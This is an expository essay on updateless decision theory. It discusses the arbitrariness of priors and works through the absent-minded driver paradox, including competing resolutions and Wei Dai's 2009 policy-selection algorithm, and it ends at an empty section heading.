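# Updateless decision theory and what a prior means when an agent can return to the same mental state

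## Priors, updating and the objection that priors are arbitrary

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice under uncertainty. The computer engineer Wei Dai first described it in 2009 in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong. It departs from Bayesian decision theory, the standard account in much of philosophy, statistics and economics. A Bayesian agent starts with probabilities for the ways the world might be, called priors, revises them as evidence comes in, and takes the action that looks best by the revised probabilities. A UDT agent chooses by its priors without revising them. Its choices therefore depend heavily on its priors, which philosophers were already criticizing as arbitrary long before 2009.

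### The basic concepts

A *possible world* is a complete way things could go. Suppose someone takes one of two coins from a drawer and tosses it once. One coin lands heads 40% of the time and the other 60% (the pair is from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*). If nothing else matters, there are four possible worlds, one for each combination of coin and result. Dai's post represents a world as a computer program that calls the agent's decision procedure as a subroutine, which makes it easier to trace what depends on the agent's choice.

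A *prior* is the set of weights an agent gives to possible worlds before it takes any observation into account. The weights sum to 1. An agent that considers the two coins equally likely gives 0.3 each to "heads-leaning coin, heads" and "tails-leaning coin, tails", and 0.2 each to "heads-leaning coin, tails" and "tails-leaning coin, heads".

*Updating* means replacing the prior with probabilities conditional on what the agent has observed. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a hypothesis H given evidence E is P(H and E) / P(E). Another 2009 post by Dai, *Probability Space & Aumann Agreement*, describes the same operation in two steps. The agent gives zero weight to every world the observation rules out, then scales up the remaining weights in proportion until they sum to 1. If the coin lands heads, the remaining weights are 0.3 and 0.2, which become 0.6 for the heads-leaning coin and 0.4 for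 the other.

The *expected utility* of an action is the average of how good its possible outcomes are, weighted by their probabilities. For an agent whose utility equals the dollars it receives, a ticket that pays $10 with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing has an expected utility of 6.

The agent's *mental state* is all the information it has when it decides, including its memories. A hotel guest who wakes on two mornings with the same memories and the same view of the ceiling is in the same mental state both times. Game theorists call a group of situations that a player cannot tell apart an "information set".

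A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action, or a chance of each action, to every mental state the agent could be in. For example, "bet if the toss was heads, otherwise pass" is a policy. A policy is *planning-optimal* if it has the highest expected utility as judged before the agent observes anything.

*Indexical uncertainty* is uncertainty about where, when or which copy one is within a world. The hotel guest may know the entire history of the week, and therefore which world is actual, but still not know whether today is Monday or Tuesday. Uncertainty about which coin came out of the drawer is ordinary uncertainty about which world is actual.

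### Why planning ahead and updating usually agree

Suppose the agent can, after seeing the toss, take a bet that wins $10 if the coin is the heads-leaning one and loses $12 otherwise. The agent could decide in advance by comparing all four policies using only the prior.

| Policy | Expected utility, judged before the toss |
|---|---|
| Always bet | 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 12 = −1.0 |
| Bet only after heads | 0.3 × 10 − 0.2 × 12 = 0.6 |
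| Bet only after tails | 0.2 × 10 − 0.3 × 12 = −1.6 |
| Never bet | 0 |

The agent could also wait, update and then choose. After heads, the bet has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2, so the agent takes it. After tails, the expected value is 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 12 = −3.2, so the agent passes. These are the same choices the agent would make under the best advance policy.

The same holds for other numbers. A policy's expected utility is a sum over worlds, which fall into two groups, those where the agent sees heads and those where it sees tails. What the agent would do after tails doesn't affect the heads group, so the agent can choose the best action for each group separately. Updating on heads just divides the heads group's total by the probability of heads (0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2), and dividing every option's total by the same positive number doesn't change their ranking.

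Economists call this agreement dynamic consistency. Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, restate the textbook result that, in any decision problem, an agent with a single prior that chooses the best rule for responding to data will still find the rule's prescription optimal once it sees the data. They contrast this with a drug regulator that publishes an approval rule and then rejects a drug that meets every condition in it. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) reviews a result in the other direction, that an agent whose later preferences always agree with its earlier plan can be represented as a Bayesian updater, though perhaps one with a mistaken view of how its evidence arises. So for ordinary agents, planning well and updating are nearly the same thing.

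However, the separation into groups works only if the payoff in a heads world does not depend on what the agent would have done after tails, and the agent remembers what it has done and learned. Dai's post on probability spaces makes the second assumption explicit. To exclude questions about which observer one is, it stipulates that every possible world contains the same number of observers, all with perfect memory and unique serial numbers.

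Game theorists call the memory condition perfect recall. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, define it using a player's complete record, meaning the information sets the player has passed through and the actions taken there. A player has perfect recall if any two situations it cannot tell apart have the same record. This requires that players never forget what they did, that they never forget what they knew, and that past, present and future have an unambiguous meaning for each player. *Absent-mindedness*, the possibility of being in the same mental state more than once in a single course of events, violates the third requirement. An example is a driver who cannot tell whether he has already passed an exit. One choice then takes effect at two points in the same world, so a sum that counts each world once under each observation no longer describes the problem.

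Milder forgetting can also lead an agent to do worse than its best advance plan. *Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games* (2016) includes a game without absent-mindedness in which a player can choose an action that is best at every information set, given its beliefs there, and get an expected utility of 2. The best advance plan gives (5 − ε)/2, which is nearly 2.5 when ε is small.

Forgetting also affects whether an agent should defer to her future beliefs. An agent who expects only to learn normally has every reason to do so. But in an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from the philosopher William Talbott, a woman eating spaghetti in March 1989 is sure of what she is eating and equally sure that she will have forgotten it in a year. She has no reason to defer to her future self about the spaghetti.

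### The objection to priors

Everything so far takes the prior for granted. The coin agent began at even odds, but neither Bayes' rule nor expected utility required that starting point. Bayesians call the search for rules that govern the starting point the problem of the priors. In a third 2009 post, *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, Dai considered several accounts of what the weights on worlds might mean and concluded that the main problem with all of them was arbitrariness. This objection has three parts.

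1. A prior should express total ignorance, yet any particular prior contains information.
2. Nothing seems to make one prior correct.
3. People with different priors can disagree without either of them making an error.

Trying to write down an ignorant prior shows why part (1) is more than a quibble. Take three ravens, each of which is either black or not. There are eight complete descriptions of the three birds, and an obvious even-handed prior gives each description probability 1/8. An agent with this prior who sees two black ravens still gives probability 1/2 to the third being black. The same would be true after two million black ravens, given a correspondingly longer list. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap preferred a different measure, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) sets out. It gives 1/4 to each possible *number* of black ravens,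 from none to three, and then divides each quarter evenly among the arrangements that produce that number. On this prior, the probability that the third raven is black rises from 1/2 to 2/3 after one black raven and to 3/4 after two. Both priors are uniform over something, but they make opposite assumptions about whether the color of some ravens is evidence about the color of others, and anyone who inspected the weights could work out which assumption each prior makes.

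Replying that people are never really ignorant, because evolution has put useful information in their genes, does not help much. Dai answers that evolution deserves trust here only to the extent that it resembles Bayesian updating. Such a process would have needed its own prior, and the demand for total ignorance then applies to that prior.

As for part (2), someone choosing a prior over possible worlds has no information about a process that selects which world is real, whereas someone assigning probabilities to a die's rolls can study the die. Carnap's later work shows the difficulty on a smaller scale. He replaced his single measure with a family of measures that differ in a parameter λ, which sets how slowly an agent learns from experience. The higher λ is, the more evidence it takes to move the agent away from an even division of probability. Critics asked what the correct value of λ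 was, and any particular answer looked arbitrary.

In part (3), the arbitrariness of the prior starts to affect decisions. Consider a second agent that has the same coin problem and utilities and also observes heads, but starts with probability 0.2 for the heads-leaning coin. Its updated probability is 0.12 / 0.44, or about 0.27, and the bet is worth −6 to it, so it declines while the first agent bets. Neither has made an arithmetic mistake or violated a rule of coherence. The game theorist Robert Aumann proved that two Bayesians with a common prior cannot hold different updated probabilities for the same event when those probabilities, and the kinds of information each could have received, are common knowledge between them. His theorem does not rule out this disagreement, because the two agents have different priors.

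### Classical answers and their limits

One long-standing answer is that there is a correct prior, which gives several alternatives equal probability if there is no known reason to favour one of them. The economist John Maynard Keynes, who criticized the idea, named it the principle of indifference. For a die that looks symmetric, the principle gives 1/6 to each face, and hardly anyone objects to that.

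The principle of indifference gives conflicting answers when a quantity can be measured in more than one way. Suppose a factory makes cubes with side lengths between 0 and 1 foot, and we want the probability that the next cube has a side of at most 1/2 foot. If length is uniformly distributed, the probability is 1/2. But such a cube has a face area of at most 1/4 square foot and a volume of at most 1/8 cubic foot, so the probability is 1/4 if area is uniform and 1/8 if volume is. The principle gives no reason to choose one of these measures over the others. A ticket that pays $1 if the side is at most 1/2 foot is therefore worth 50, 25 or 12.5 cents, depending on a choice of description that carries no evidence about the cubes.

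The physicist Edwin Jaynes tried to repair the principle of indifference by requiring the same probabilities for any two problems in which one has the same knowledge, so that changing the units or description cannot change the answer. This works for a square with a side between 1 and 4 centimetres. His method gives equal weight to each doubling of the side, 1 to 2 and 2 to 4, so the probability of a side below 2 is 1/2, and restating the problem in areas gives the same answer. The method does not work for the cube factory, where the range is 0 to 1. That range contains infinitely many halvings, and infinitely many equal positive weights cannot sum to 1. The method therefore needs a smallest cube, which the problem does not specify.

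The philosopher Roger White defends the principle differently. He blames such puzzles on the judgements people start from, since the evidence cannot really be symmetric both between lengths and between areas. He may well be right, but this leaves open which judgement to give up. Other philosophers would have the ignorant agent hold a range of probabilities instead of a single number. This may describe ignorance more accurately, but Lim and Park note that agents who plan for the worst case over a set of priors, and then update every prior in the set, may no longer want to follow their plan.

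Subjective Bayesians give up the search for a correct prior and permit any coherent one. Their critics reply that this allows almost any prior, including those that prevent an agent from learning from experience. The usual defence is that shared evidence will bring people's beliefs together. In the coin example, the bet is worth taking when the odds on the heads-leaning coin exceed 1.2 to 1. The first agent starts at odds of 1 to 1 and the second at 1 to 4. Every head multiplies both agents' odds by 1.5 and every tail divides them by 1.5. After seeing the same tosses, they disagree about the bet if heads lead by one, two or three, and agree on taking it once heads lead by four. An agent that began at one in a million would need a lead of 35. As the tosses continue, all three agents approach certainty about the same coin.

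Theorems from the 1960s onwards generalise the point, but they rest on several demanding assumptions. Both agents must receive the same evidence indefinitely, and they must agree on what has probability zero, because no evidence can raise a zero. The proofs also use countable additivity, a rule about adding up infinitely many probabilities that some Bayesians reject. Even then, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the theorems show only that each agent must be certain beforehand that their opinions will merge, not that they will. The philosopher Gordon Belot finds that certainty rather arrogant. In *Bayesianism, Convergence and Social Epistemology*, Shaffer (2008) argues that members of real scientific communities often differ in their beliefs in important ways, which he takes to have dire implications for the convergence defence.

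In a related proposal, Lin (2025) argues in *The Problem of the Priors, or Posteriors?* that some rules should apply directly to the probabilities an agent holds after seeing evidence, and that one can work backwards from them to the prior. If an agent must approach certainty that all ravens are black in a world where every raven is black, its prior cannot be the one under which it never learns from evidence. This requirement rules out some of the worst priors but leaves an enormous range. An agent can satisfy it whether it starts at 1% or 99% for "all ravens are black".

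None of this helps an agent that has to act before the evidence is in. The two coin agents will agree eventually, but after one toss one of them is willing to bet and the other is not, and the theorems don't establish who is right. The problem is harder for an agent that does not update. Its policy can include responses to evidence, so in ordinary cases it behaves like other agents once the tosses accumulate. But when the best policy requires a different choice from the one it would make after updating, its original weights still determine what it does. The essay *Coherent Care*, whose author defends UDT, accepts that the need to supply a prior is a real drawback of the theory, and treats what a prior is in real life as one of the main philosophical questions for its adherents.

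Under UDT, an agent never updates its prior. It finds the policy with the highest expected utility under that prior and follows it in whatever mental state it is in. Some proponents interpret the prior's weights as how much the agent cares about each world, rather than how likely it thinks each world is. The question is whether this interpretation answers the three-part objection or whether the same objection then applies to how much the agent cares about each world.

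## Recognising when updating gives bad advice: the absent-minded driver

In the absent-minded driver, a small problem about a drive home, planning ahead and updating lead to different choices. The economists Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) introduced it in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, and the journal published a symposium of responses alongside their paper.

A man sits in a bar, planning his drive home. To get home, which is worth 4 to him, he must take the second exit from the highway. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he drives past both, he ends up at a motel, worth 1. The two exits look the same, and when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed the other. He knows all this while he is still in the bar.

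### The best plan

The driver is in the same mental state at both junctions, so his policy is a single number, p, the chance that he drives on. We can imagine that he consults a randomising device afresh each time he reaches a junction. He takes the first exit with probability 1 − p and gets 0. He takes the second with probability p(1 − p) and gets 4. He passes both with probability p² and gets 1. The expected payoff is

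4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

The slope of this expression is 4 − 6p, which is zero at p = 2/3. So the planning-optimal policy is to drive on with probability 2/3, which gives an expected payoff of 4/3.

Without randomising he does worse. Always exiting gives 0, always driving on gives 1, and neither gets him home. Tossing a fair coin at each junction already has an expected payoff of 1.25, because separate tosses let him drive on at the first junction and exit at the second despite being in the same mental state. A single toss in the bar that fixed his action for the whole trip would have an expected payoff of only 1/2.

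Randomising does not usually help an agent with no opponent to outguess. Building on work by John Isbell from 1957, Piccione and Rubinstein prove that it can help only if the agent is absent-minded, meaning that it can return to the same mental state. Otherwise, some policy without randomising is at least as good as any policy with it.

### The conflict at the junction

Suppose first that the driver cannot randomise and has decided always to drive on. When he reaches a junction, he considers it equally likely to be the first or the second, because his policy takes him past both on every trip. Exiting now would be worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2, while the plan is worth only 1. He wants to exit, although he always knew he would reach a junction and his preferences haven't changed. If he then reflects that he would have exited at the first junction for the same reason, he concludes that this must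 be the first and that he should drive on.

Randomising does not remove the conflict. Let a be the probability that he is at the first junction. If he is there, a policy of driving on with probability p is worth 4p − 3p², as it was in the bar. If he is at the second, it is worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × 4 = 4 − 3p. He therefore maximises

a(4p − 3p²) + (1 − a)(4 − 3p),

which is greatest at p = (7a − 3)/(6a), provided that this is not negative. The answer equals 2/3 only if a = 1, meaning that he is sure he has not passed a junction yet.

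That certainty is hard to justify. A driver who follows the plan reaches the second junction on two trips out of three, so he visits the first junction three times for every two visits to the second. This makes a = 3/5, and the formula then gives p = 1/3. In the car, he calculates that switching p from 2/3 to 1/3 would raise his expected payoff from 1.6 to 1.8. But calculated from the bar, a policy of 1/3 has an expected payoff of 1, a quarter less than the plan's.

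Even a driver who keeps to the plan seems to change how much he values the trip for no reason. *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, Piccione and Rubinstein's (1997) reply to the symposium, discusses this puzzle, which the computer scientists Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern raised. In the bar, the driver considers 4/3 a fair price for giving up the trip, but as soon as he reaches a junction he would refuse it, because he now values the trip at 1.6.

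One problem with p = 1/3 is that it mixes two policies. The figure of 3/5 is calculated as if the driver used 2/3 at any earlier junction, but if this reasoning persuades him now, it would have persuaded him then too. If he expects to use 1/3 throughout, a becomes 3/4 and the formula gives 1/2. If he expects to use 1/2 throughout, a becomes 2/3 and the formula gives 5/12. The answers settle at 4/9, where the formula gives the same policy that was used to calculate a. Piccione and Rubinstein call this policy time consistent, since a driver who follows it never wants to change it. Its expected payoff, judged from the bar, is about 1.19, which is still lower than the plan's.

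### Counting the same trip twice

A more careful driver would connect a to p from the start. For every visit to the first junction there are p visits to the second, so a = 1/(1 + p). Substituting this into the formula gives

(8p − 6p²)/(1 + p),

which is greatest at p = √(7/3) − 1, or about 0.53. This policy is worth about 1.275 from the bar. It is an improvement on 4/9, but it still falls short of 4/3 although the driver's beliefs now match his policy exactly.

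In 900 trips with p = 2/3, the driver typically takes the first exit 300 times, gets home 200 times and ends up at the motel 400 times, for a total payoff of 1,200. With p = 1/2, which is close to 0.53 and easier to count, he takes the first exit 450 times, gets home 225 times and ends up at the motel 225 times, for a total of 1,125, which is 75 less.

Now suppose he records the trip's eventual payoff each time he visits a junction. With p = 2/3 there are 1,500 visits, and the recorded payoffs add up to 2,400, because every trip that pays anything passes through both junctions and is recorded twice. The average is 1.6. With p = 1/2 there are 1,350 visits and a recorded total of 2,250, so the average is 1.67. Changing p from 2/3 to 1/2 therefore raises the average per visit even though it lowers the driver's actual income.

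| Chance of driving on | How one arrives at it | Value per trip | Average per junction visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | Best response to a = 3/5 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 4/9 | Time consistent | 1.19 | 1.64 |
| about 0.53 | Highest average per visit | 1.28 | 1.67 |
| 2/3 | Planning-optimal | 1.33 | 1.60 |
| 1 | Best without randomising | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Updating normally divides every option's value by the same number. Here the divisor is the expected number of junction visits, 1 + p, which depends on the policy being evaluated. Policies with fewer expected visits get a smaller divisor, so they look better than they are.

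JBlack, commenting on dadadarren's post *Absent-Minded Driver and Self-Locating Probabilities* (2021), describes a more extreme case. A road has 1,000 junctions. The first exit pays $100, the second pays nothing and every later exit pays $101, while driving past them all pays nothing. Always exiting earns $100. Exiting with a 2% chance at each junction earns about $99.00 per trip, yet the average per junction visit is about $100.92, because most visits occur on long trips that pay $101. JBlack points out that the higher average would matter in a different game, where a different person decides at each junction and each of them receives the full prize. Each visit counted in the average would then earn its own prize, whereas the absent-minded driver is paid once per trip however many decisions he makes.

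### Holding the other junction fixed

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny any inconsistency, though they accept that the driver's considerations in the bar differ from those at a junction. They start by observing that at a junction the driver can determine only what he does there, and that he knows any reasoning that convinces him at one junction will convince him at the other.

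So the driver should treat his probability q of driving on at the other junction as fixed, and look for the best probability p of driving on at this one. A policy q is *action-optimal* if p = q is a best choice given that q. The chance that he is at the first junction depends on q, not on p, so it is 1/(1 + q).

If he is at the first junction, exiting pays 0 and driving on takes him to the second, where he can expect q × 1 + (1 − q) × 4 = 4 − 3q. If he is at the second, driving on costs him 3, because he gets the motel instead of home. Weighting the two cases, his gain from driving on is

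[(4 − 3q) − 3q]/(1 + q) = (4 − 6q)/(1 + q).

When q is below 2/3, the gain from driving on is positive, and he should drive on for certain. When q is above 2/3, he should exit for certain. Neither choice is consistent with driving on with probability q. At q = 2/3 the gain is zero, both actions are worth 1.6, and driving on with probability 2/3 is as good as any other choice. The driver at the junction therefore reaches the same plan he made in the bar.

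The two calculations agree because 4 − 6q is also the slope of the planning formula at p = q. If the driver raises p slightly while planning in the bar, he changes his behaviour at both junctions. The effect on his expected payoff, per unit of p, is the effect at the first junction, 4 − 3p, plus the effect at the second, −3, multiplied by the chance p of getting there. The junction calculation adds the same two effects and divides them by 1 + q. This divisor is the same for every p he considers, so it doesn't change which p is best.

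Piccione and Rubinstein already proved in their original paper that any planning-optimal policy passes this kind of test if randomised policies are available. They called the test modified multiself consistency, because it treats the driver as several selves who take one another's behaviour as given.

The converse does not hold. The test checks whether the driver would gain by changing his action at one junction, so it can miss a better policy that requires a change at all of them. Aumann and colleagues give an example with three indistinguishable junctions, which dadadarren discusses. The exits are worth 7, 0 and 22 in order, and driving past all three is worth 2. If the driver continues with probability p at each junction, the value of his policy in advance is 7 − 7p + 22p² − 20p³. Always exiting is best and is worth 7. But p = 7/30 and p = 1/2, where the slope is zero, are also action-optimal,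 although they are worth only about 6.3 and 6.5. The policy p = 7/30 is even a local minimum.

With p = 1/2, the driver's expected payoff at a junction is 50/7, or about 7.14, which looks better than the 7 he gets from always exiting. Aumann and colleagues answer that the driver has to coordinate with himself, and that he can do this only before he starts out because he is absent-minded. Dadadarren finds this ad hoc, since even separate people playing a coordination game might well settle on the option that promises them the most. That seems a fair complaint about the explanation, but the driver still has no reason to prefer p = 1/2, because 7.14 is another average over visits and the trip is worth only 6.5.

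The method also fails if the driver cannot randomise. At each junction, the driver wants to do the opposite of what they expect to do at the other, so neither policy passes, although always driving on is clearly better than always exiting.

Piccione and Rubinstein raise a more basic objection in their reply. They ask what "mysterious psychic process" would lead the driver to think that changing his current action has no bearing on what he does later in identical circumstances. They make a similar complaint about the economist Itzhak Gilboa, who models the driver as two agents, each equally likely to act first. The plan is an equilibrium of Gilboa's game, but the game has another equilibrium in which one agent always exits and the other always drives on, which is worth 2 on average. No absent-minded driver could achieve that, because he can't know which agent he is supposed to be.

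### Simply carrying out the plan

Wei Dai asked in 2009 why the driver should not just remember his plan, or work it out again at each junction, and follow it. UDT recommends doing this. Aumann and colleagues also arrive at 2/3, but Dai objected that their method is more complicated, still requires a probability of being at the first junction, and can produce several answers when only one is planning-optimal. The planning calculation avoids these problems and works whether or not the driver can randomise.

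A driver who is deciding whether to exit should ignore the question of which exit he is at, because his plan already takes into account any information that distinguishes the junctions. Suppose each junction has an unreliable sign reading "first" or "second", and each sign is independently right 70% of the time. The driver now has two possible mental states, and his policy can assign a different action to each. He can compare policies without calculating the probability that he is at either junction. The best policy is to drive on after "first" and exit after "second". It gives him a 70% chance of passing the first junction and then a 70% chance of exiting at the second, so it is worth 0.49 × 4 + 0.21 × 1 = 2.17.

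Piccione and Rubinstein describe a test that seems to count against the plan. The driver runs a program to choose his action at each junction, and the program then offers to replace itself with one that always drives on with some other probability. If the program follows the plan and the offer is 1/3, accepting seems to raise the expected payoff from 1.6 to 1.8, as long as the driver believes he refused any earlier offer. Refusing is the better choice for every offer only if the program follows the time-consistent policy of 4/9. They add that it is easy to find another test that 4/9 fails.

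This result depends on the driver's belief about earlier refusals. A driver who accepts the offer now would also have accepted it at the first junction, so his choice is between always accepting, which is worth 1, and always refusing, which is worth 4/3. By this reasoning he should refuse. Piccione and Rubinstein call commitment to the planning-optimal policy "obviously the normative rule of behavior", but they decline to say that this resolves the paradox, because they find some appeal both in assuming that the driver controls only his present action and in assuming that he also controls his future ones.

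### The case for updating anyway

The philosopher Silvia Milano and the economist Andrés Perea give the most developed defence of p ≈ 0.53 in *Rational updating at the crossroads* (2024). They reject the assumption that the driver learns nothing at a junction. They divide the trip into two periods and combine each with the three possible destinations, which gives six possibilities. A driver who takes the first exit spends the second period on the bad road. For each destination, they give the two periods equal weight.

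Seeing a junction rules out one of the six possibilities, the second period of a trip ending on the bad road. Updating on this by Bayes' rule gives a probability of 1/(1 + p) of being at the first junction and an expected payoff of (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p), the same expression as before. Milano and Perea accept that 2/3 is the best policy when judged from the bar. They argue that the driver's later preference for 0.53 is an ordinary response to new evidence and therefore not an inconsistency.

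The equal weights matter a great deal. Let g be the weight on the first period, given that the trip ends on the bad road. Keeping the other weights at 1/2, the expected payoff at a junction is

(4p − 3p²)/(p + g(1 − p)).

If g = 1, the denominator is 1 and the best policy is 2/3, as Milano and Perea point out. If g = 1/4, the best policy is about 0.41. It would be odd if the driver's choice at a junction depended on how much weight he gives to a later period on a road where he has no decisions left.

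Milano and Perea appeal to symmetry to justify the equal weights, but their more substantial argument is based on betting. A *Dutch strategy* is a set of bets, made at different times, that the agent would accept one by one but that together guarantee a loss. They consider one bet offered in the bar and another offered at every junction, both on whether the driver will reach a "safe harbour", meaning home or the motel.

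Suppose the driver follows the plan and therefore, while he is in the bar, gives a probability of 2/3 to reaching a safe harbour. He accepts a bet that wins $19 if he reaches one and loses $30 if he doesn't. At each junction, still using 2/3, he accepts a bet that loses $10 if he reaches a safe harbour and wins $21 if he doesn't. Each bet has a positive expected value at that probability. But he loses $1 overall if he reaches a safe harbour, because he has made the junction bet twice, and $9 if he takes the bad road, because he has made it only once.

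Milano and Perea prove that a driver is safe from every Dutch strategy of this form if and only if his odds on a safe harbour at a junction are double his odds in the bar. Here that means odds of 4 to 1, or a probability of 4/5, which is what Bayesian updating with equal weights gives.

The theorem is correct, but it does not support driving on with probability 0.53. It relates the driver's betting odds at two times, and it holds for any policy between 0 and 1. A driver who follows the plan and bets at 4 to 1 at each junction is safe. A driver who never calculates odds at a junction, and instead considers the total effect of accepting the junction bet whenever it comes up, is also safe. Getting from the theorem to 0.53 also requires assuming that the driver should use his junction probabilities to choose the policy with the highest expected payoff. Those probabilities are right for the junction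 bets because the bets pay out at every visit, whereas the trip pays out only once.

Aumann, Hart and Perry show how separate these questions are in a companion note, *The Forgetful Passenger*. A lottery ticket costs $30 and pays $100 if the car passes both junctions, which happens on a quarter of trips. Buying a ticket at the start has an expected loss of $5. Buying one at every junction the car reaches, however, has an expected profit of $5 per trip, because tickets bought at the second junction win half the time. A sensible passenger therefore turns down the ticket at the start and buys one at each junction, but where the car should go doesn't change.

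Milano and Perea's discussion of commitment makes their position harder to accept. If the driver must choose in the bar and cannot change his policy later, they say he should choose 2/3. If committing is optional, they think it is not rational to commit to either policy, since he would regret 2/3 once on the road and has no reason in the bar to choose 0.53. But he can foresee in the bar that leaving the decision until he is on the road will lower his expected payoff by about 0.06 per trip, or about 52 over 900 trips.

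They also offer a model in which the conflict does not arise. In it, being absent-minded means driving past an exit without noticing it, and the driver is uncertain whether this will happen at neither exit, one or both. When he sees an exit, he learns that he is not absent-minded at both. This never changes his decision, because if he had been absent-minded at both, he would have ended up at the motel whatever he chose. The model is coherent, but it changes the problem, because the original driver notices both junctions and has to decide at each.

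### Whether "I am at the first junction" is an event

Others respond that the driver should not have introduced a at all. In ordinary probability, an event either happens or does not happen on each trial. "I am at the first junction" is not an event in this sense, because on a trip that passes both junctions it is true at one time and false at another. "I reach a junction" is an event, but it happens on every trip, so conditioning on it changes no probabilities. The driver therefore still maximises 4p − 3p², which gives p = 2/3.

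Dadadarren holds a view of this kind, arguing that probabilities about one's own location are invalid and any payoff calculated from them is meaningless. *Against Self-Location* (2024) makes the weaker claim that there is never a rationally compelling way to assign credences that concern only one's own location, and that for practical purposes such credences just encode the agent's goals.

The stronger view goes too far. Piccione and Rubinstein define the driver's belief as something anyone could measure, the long-run proportion of junction visits that are to the first junction. Another commenter on dadadarren's post, who goes by Measure, simulated the trip with p = 4/9 and found that 9/13 of the decisions occurred at the first junction, matching the formula 1/(1 + p).

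Piccione and Rubinstein also consider another sensible way to count, which gives each trip its ordinary probability and divides that equally among the junctions the trip visits. Under the plan, the chance of being at the first junction is then 1/3 + (2/3)/2 = 2/3, compared with 3/5 when every visit counts in full. They say they have no firm view about which way of counting is right.

Grove and Halpern observed that if the driver weights each combination of trip and junction in the divided way, his expected payoff at a junction always equals his expected payoff in the bar, which would remove the conflict over what to do. However, Piccione and Rubinstein show that a driver who bets by these weights can lose money. Suppose a coin toss decides whether he passes one decision point or two indistinguishable ones. He will accept a bet that wins $1.10 if there is one point and loses $1 if there are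 two, but with two points he makes the bet twice and loses $2.

So counting every visit in full suits bets that pay at every visit, while dividing each trip's weight among its visits suits a payoff that comes once per trip. This fits the weaker claim in *Against Self-Location* fairly well. The driver can choose a probability for "I am at the first junction" once he knows what he will use it for, but he does not need one to decide whether to exit.

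### Signs of the problem

The most direct check is to follow one course of events from beginning to end and see whether the agent decides more than once in the same mental state. Memory loss is only one way this can happen. Piccione and Rubinstein mention a driver who can picture every junction perfectly but can't work out that he is at the seventeenth. They also describe Isbell's interpretation, an organisation whose agents act in different places on the same instructions because it can't send each of them separate ones. If two of them can act in the same course of events, the organisation is in the absent-minded driver's position even though nobody has forgotten anything.

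Another warning sign is that an agent cannot say how likely it is to be in a given place until it has decided what to do. The driver's chance of being at the first junction is 1/2 if he always drives on and 1 if he always exits. In standard decision theory, the probability of a state should not depend on the agent's act, but the probability of "I am at the second junction" does.

A benefit from randomising when there is no opponent is also suspicious, and so is a predictable change in the agent's expected payoff. The driver's expected payoff, for example, rises from 4/3 to 1.6 when he reaches a junction he was certain to reach.

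These signs miss some cases in which updating gives bad advice, such as when the payoff in one world depends on what the agent would have done after a different observation. This can happen if someone predicts the agent's behaviour and rewards it accordingly. The LessWrong page *absent minded driver dilemma* notes that nobody is predicting the driver and that he causes all his difficulties himself.

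Forgetting can cause trouble even when the agent is not absent-minded, but in a large class of problems it does not. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that a policy is planning-optimal exactly when it is time consistent, provided that two conditions hold. First, the agent can never return to the same mental state. Second, whenever two situations that the agent cannot tell apart began to differ because of a chance event, the agent must have passed through the same mental states on the way to both. An agent that sees how a coin landed and then forgets usually violates the second condition. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018) point out that a finite game with several players need not have an equilibrium if the players have imperfect recall and randomise separately at each decision.

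## Computing an updateless policy step by step

The absent-minded driver's best policy takes one line to calculate. For problems with more worlds and mental states, it helps to do the same calculation in a fixed order.

1. List the possible worlds and give each its prior weight.
2. In each world, find every point where the outcome depends on what the agent chooses, and note the mental state that the choice belongs to. Include any point where somebody else works out what the agent would do.
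3. List the policies. A policy must prescribe the same action, or the same chance of each action, wherever the mental state is the same.
4. For each policy, follow every world to its end and record how good the result is.
5. Multiply each result by the weight of its world and add up the products.
6. Pick the policy with the highest total and, in any mental state, do what it prescribes.

For the driver, these steps give 2/3. The agent uses an observation only to identify its mental state, and so which part of the policy applies. In *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, a short exposition on LessWrong, AlephNeil (2010) calls the theory extremely simple in essence, since the agent just maximises its unconditional expected utility.

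### Dai's algorithm of 2009

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai treats the agent as a program, S, that receives an input X, containing all its memories and sensory data, and returns an output Y. If S returns Y on input X, every program that calls S with that input receives Y, and we can trace what the program does next. Dai also counts programs that contain a subroutine logically equivalent to S. Because that subroutine always gives the same output as S, the agent's choice of Y determines what it returns too. This is why step 2 includes other people's predictions.

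The agent comes with a list of programs it cares about, P1, P2 and so on, and a utility function U over their joint histories. A history E1 is the complete record of what happens when P1 runs, and a joint history E = ⟨E1, E2, …⟩ contains one such record for each program. McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the algorithm out formally. For each output Y, the agent has a probability M(X, Y, E) that the programs would produce the joint history E if it returned Y on input X. It returns the output with the highest value of

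Σ M(X, Y, E) U(E),

where the sum runs over all joint histories.

There are no weights on worlds in this formula. M expresses the agent's uncertainty about how the programs would run, while U gives a single number to the whole collection of histories. Weights appear in a special case, when the agent's preferences about what happens in one program do not depend on what happens in the others. Utility then splits into a sum,

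U(E) = w1·u1(E1) + w2·u2(E2) + …,

and Dai describes the agent as having a probability distribution over programs together with a utility function for each one.

The special case excludes, for example, an agent that cares about two worlds and wants a certain symphony to survive in at least one of them. The agent gives utility 1 to any joint history in which the symphony survives somewhere, and 0 otherwise. Saving the symphony in the second world therefore adds 1 if it is lost in the first, and 0 if it survives there. No pair of weights can reproduce this, because in a weighted sum the second world's contribution is the same whatever happens in the first. The general algorithm can handle this agent, but steps 1 and 5 assume that preferences split into a weighted sum over worlds.

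### Choosing the whole policy at once

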